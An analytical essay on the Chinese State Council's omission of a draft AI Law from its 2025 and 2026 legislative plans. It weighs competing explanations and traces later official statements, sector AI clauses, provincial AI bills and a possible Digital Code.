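The State Council gave no reason in its 2025 plan for dropping the draft AI Law, but lack of a drafter was not the cause. At the end of 2024, an NPC committee responded to delegates who wanted an AI Law to protect state secrets and prevent AI-driven espionage. The committee said the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting and already had a "framework draft", according to *February 2025* (Changhao, 2025). The committee also promised to urge the drafters to go faster. Less than six months later, the State Council left the law out of its plan.

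### Four explanations

One explanation is that officials put industrial growth ahead of a binding general law. Wang Hongyu, of the NPCSC's legal drafting staff, came closest to an official statement of this view in 2024, when he argued that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. But Geopolitechs also reports that Wang wanted to use legislation to build up China's industrial advantages, so he didn't oppose an AI law itself. If growth was the reason, we would expect officials to delay licensing and liability rules, and to include a lot of support for industry in any general law they wrote.

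Regulators have used this kind of argument against another technology law. When delegates proposed a Chips Law in 2024, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) replied that the effects on industry, competition and foreign relations needed more study, and the NPC committee handling the bill agreed. Changhao reports no such reservations about the AI Law.

The growth explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation of AI, so the preference for growth predates the 2023 listing. The explanation works only if growth mattered more in 2025 than in 2023. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions offer some support for this, since they set dates for adopting AI but none for legislation.

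Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, offers a different account in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He says China is writing narrow rules for particular fields first and will make a unified AI law "when conditions are in place and the time is ripe". He gives three reasons for this order. Narrow rules have already dealt with real problems, such as the misuse of facial recognition. Uses of AI differ so much between industries that a general law could end up as empty principles. Court cases and local experiments can supply the experience a national law would need.

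Zhi predicts more sector rules now and a named law later, but it's hard to say how much later. He says the timing depends on how well lawmakers understand the technology, its uses in industry and existing regulation, and none of these has a threshold that an outsider could check. His priorities for the next three to five years include clearer liability, rules on training data, and moving requirements such as algorithm filing from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. He was speaking as an academic in July 2026, so his account is not first-hand evidence of why the State Council changed its list.

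*人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium of Chinese legal scholars, reported that support for faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, though scholars still disagreed about its aims and structure. In the Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University favoured a framework that would settle which body decides what, and by which procedure. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, criticised calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation for treating AI as one uniform thing and letting anxiety about risk drive the law.

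The third possibility is that little changed in 2025, because the AI Law had only ever been a preparatory item. Trivium China leaned toward this view, writing that the law had not moved up in priority. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, likewise treats AI's place in the NPC's 2025 and 2026 plans as a sign that dedicated legislation is still under consideration. On this view, drafting continued out of public view and the title should return to the plans.

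Finally, lawmakers may be absorbing AI into other statutes, or may one day put it in a Digital Code (数字法典) covering data, networks and AI. The evidence for this comes more from how lawmakers usually legislate than from anything officials have said about the AI Law. The Cybersecurity Law gained its AI article in 2025. That same year, delegates proposed a law on cross-border data flows and another on data resources, and the National Data Administration responded to both by pointing to its existing policies, Changhao reports. If officials take the same view of AI, talk of a general law should fade as AI clauses accumulate in other laws.

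These explanations overlap. Wang, for instance, favoured both growth and narrow rules.

### What happened to other preparatory items

The view that little has changed depends on how much a bill's absence from a plan proves. The later history of other bills on the State Council's 2023 preparatory list gives some idea. The table follows four of them, including the two listed immediately before and after the AI Law.

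| Draft law | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Development Planning Law | Preparatory | Under review by the NPCSC | Passed in March |
| Telecommunications Law | Preparatory | Preparatory | Preparatory |
| Radio and Television Law | Preparatory | Preparatory | Preparatory |
| Pharmacists Law | Preparatory | Not listed | Preparatory |
| AI Law | Preparatory | Not listed | Not listed |

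A preparatory item can move quickly, as the National Development Planning Law did. The State Council included it among its draft laws for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025), and the NPCSC reviewed it three times before sending it to the full NPC. The Telecommunications Law, by contrast, was still on the preparatory tier in 2026, as it had been in 2019.

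The Pharmacists Law is the most useful comparison because it also disappeared in 2025. It returned in 2026, and both the State Council and the NPCSC now list it as a preparatory item. A bill's absence for one year therefore doesn't show that officials have abandoned it.

But there was a stronger reason for the Pharmacists Law to return. It was a numbered Category I project in the five-year plan, so ministries that left it out for a year still had a commitment to meet. AI was mentioned only in a phrase in the paragraph on unlisted bills, and nobody had a similar commitment to produce a law called the AI Law.

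Some drafting also goes on outside the annual lists. An NPC committee and 18 other agencies began work on a Digital Economy Promotion Law in May 2024, and the committee hoped to submit it "as soon as possible". The law is on neither tier of the NPCSC's 2026 plan. The project may have stalled, or the drafters may need more time. Changhao's account of the committee reports also mentions a separate Party plan for legislation in "major and emerging fields", which included a Child Welfare Law and a Defence Industry Law. It is unknown whether that plan includes AI.

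The AI law's absence in 2025 is thus weak evidence on its own. Its absence again in 2026, when the Pharmacists Law had returned, is stronger evidence because it makes a clerical omission or a one-year pause less likely. The science ministry could still be working on its draft, however.

### The 2026 work report and plans

In October 2025, before the 2026 legislative plans came out, the Party leadership called for better AI governance through improved laws, regulations and policies. The call was part of its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan for the economy, according to Cao (2026) in *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. As in 2017, the leadership was asking for a body of rules, not a single statute.

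The NPCSC was cautious again in March. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, Zhao (2026) promised to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors". AI was the only sector he named, whereas a year earlier he had named it alongside other emerging fields. That may be a small sign of priority, but he still promised only research, and the bills he named for the year did not include an AI law.

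Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPCSC and of the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese-language Global Times, that officials still needed to study at what level and in what form to legislate on AI. If he was right, whether to pass a standalone law was still undecided in March 2026, more than a year after a ministry had produced a framework draft for one. Li Shiliang, an NPC delegate and lawyer, told the same newspaper that current rules were fragmented and that China lacked an overarching law to set common principles and divide responsibilities.

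The State Council went further in its plan of 11 May, promising to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI (加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法). In 2025 it had promised only to "advance" legislative work, without the word "comprehensive" (综合性). The addition matters because another article like the one in the Cybersecurity Law would hardly count as comprehensive. In the same passage, it also promised faster legislation on key uses of AI and on the elements that AI systems share, such as data, computing power and algorithms.

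The annex, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 submission items and 28 preparatory items, none of which is an AI bill. The State Council didn't list an AI regulation of its own either. The wording 综合性立法 (comprehensive legislation) leaves the State Council free to write one statute or several, since the term doesn't necessarily mean a comprehensive law (综合性法律), which is what the NPCSC had called for in finance in 2024.

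Outbound investment advanced faster than AI. Both had only a sentence in the 2025 plan. In 2026, AI got a stronger sentence but still no project, while outbound investment became a numbered project, with the Ministry of Justice, the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce as drafters. A general promise thus became a specific text within a year, although the text was a State Council regulation and not a statute.

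The NPCSC released its own plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the same day. It lists 15 bills already under review or passed and 19 for first review, none of them on AI. The "healthy development" of AI appears at the end of the preparatory tier, after 22 bills listed by title. The committee attached the same instruction as in 2025, to press on with research and drafting.

An untitled topic on this tier can refer to specific bills. The plan lists "agricultural support and promotion" in the same sentence as AI. A few months earlier, the NPC's agriculture committee had found two bills necessary, a new Agricultural Insurance Law and an update of the law on farm machinery, and had promised to push for agricultural projects in the 2026 plan. The agricultural topic probably refers to those two bills. The AI topic could likewise refer to the science ministry's draft, so the lack of a title in the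 NPCSC's plan is not strong evidence against a standalone law.

In 2024, finance and AI were both topics without a named law. By September 2026, the Financial Law had gone to the NPCSC for review, according to 新京报's *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (2026). AI legislation was still at the research and drafting stage.

The May plans count against the strongest version of the growth explanation, that officials had given up on a general law. They fit Zhi's account better, because the State Council promised both comprehensive legislation and rules for particular elements and uses. CCTV News reports that sixteen days after the State Council's plan came out, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, similarly praised the "small, fast and agile" (小快灵) style of lawmaking and promised to speed up research on comprehensive AI legislation. She added the word "research" (研究), which made the promise sound less advanced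 than it had in the plan.

### The NDRC names an AI Law

The AI Law reappeared by name on 31 July, in a press briefing rather than a plan. Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesperson, said the agency would speed up the legislative process for an AI Law (人工智能法) as part of balancing development with security, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) put the name in Chinese title marks (《》). Jiang was speaking aloud, so the reporter chose the marks, which can make the law look like an official bill.

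This is the best evidence from 2026 that a standalone law was still an active project. It came from the agency that coordinates the "AI Plus" initiative, whose main concern is economic development. Jiang also spoke of monitoring AI's risks and dealing with its effects on jobs and incomes, so he did not treat growth as a reason to avoid a law.

Still, the remark was about speed and came with no date, drafter or draft. The NDRC can press other ministries and write bills itself, as it is doing with the revised Price Law, but it cannot put a bill on the NPCSC's agenda on its own.

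Officials later used looser wording. A 新京报 headline on 2 November quoted Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice as calling for "AI-related legislation" (人工智能相关立法). Caixin reports that a day later Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法). Wang said this would follow a systematic review of China's experience in governing AI and provide the main pillars of a system of AI laws and regulations. A second line of work would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses.

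"Foundational" goes further than the May plan. It suggests a text that other rules would build on, most naturally a single AI Law. But the NDRC didn't use that title this time, and the reports don't explain why. Jiang may have used "AI Law" in July as shorthand for whatever the ministries were preparing, so the difference between the two briefings doesn't show another change of policy.

In its next votes, on 6 November, the NPCSC passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and revised the Water Law, but it did not vote on an AI bill. Its only decision on AI was to ratify the agreement setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Antarctica law had been a preparatory item in the NPCSC's 2025 plan, so such an item can become law in eighteen months when there is a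 finished draft. The government had still not published a finished draft of an AI law.

### AI rules in other laws and in the provinces

Lawmakers kept adding AI rules to other laws in 2026. The revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which reached the NPCSC in August, would set rules for self-driving cars. According to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026), a self-driving car would have to pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules, and its owner would have to register it, before it could go on the road. If the car broke those rules, the manufacturer or importer would be penalized. Companies would also be responsible for the car's road, network and data safety, and could not exaggerate what its self-driving functions can do.

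This is much more concrete than the AI article in the Cybersecurity Law. It deals with responsibility for one use of AI, in a field where the State Council asked in 2017 for rules to be written faster. It also shows the limit of adding AI rules to existing laws, since a traffic law can't settle who pays when a medical or financial AI system causes harm.

Local legislatures are trying out broader rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022. By October 2026 Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had bills in first review, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third review, according to Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* (2026). The titles all present the bills as promoting the industry, but the bills also impose duties. Under Jiangsu's draft, providers in fields such as health care, finance and justice would have to explain algorithmic decisions that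 affect someone's rights, if that person asks. Hangzhou has drafted a clause against using AI as a pretext for layoffs.

The experts and local drafters whom Outlook Weekly interviewed saw these bills as preparation for national legislation, not a replacement for it. They said liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions needed national law. They also wanted national law to establish that AI has no legal personality and that humans are responsible for it. This would answer the question about AI's legal subject that the State Council left open in 2017. He Jie, a member of the national political advisory body, had argued similarly in March for letting local governments legislate first.

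AI clauses have multiplied, as the absorption theory predicts, but talk of a general law has increased instead of fading. Zhi's sequence of narrow rules followed by a unified law accounts for both, partly because it sets no deadline. It could fit the evidence for years even if a general law never came.

### A Digital Code

There is little official support so far for a Digital Code. The NPCSC's plans for 2025 and 2026 name only one code, the Ecological and Environmental Code, and the State Council's 2026 list contains none. The NPCSC's 2026 plan mentions codification (纂) as one of several general methods of lawmaking. Liu Fengjing, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, writes in *法典编纂的过程管理及程序化转型* (2025) that China has entered an age of codification, but warns that codification is slow, runs into repeated obstacles and produces enormous texts.

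Work on the environmental code was publicly visible well before it passed. The NPCSC formed a special working group to draft it and aimed to enact it by 2028. It then reviewed the whole draft twice and individual parts twice more before the NPC voted in March 2026. There is no public sign of a similar group for digital law.

A code would not necessarily replace a standalone AI Law either. The drafters of the environmental code used it to cover pollution liability insurance, which delegates had wanted in a separate law. But they planned only general provisions on climate change, and the environment ministry had already completed a separate draft Climate Change Response Law. Lawmakers would also have fewer statutes to combine for AI than they did for the environment, because most binding AI rules are still ministry rules. They would probably have to turn many of those into statutes before they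 had much to codify.
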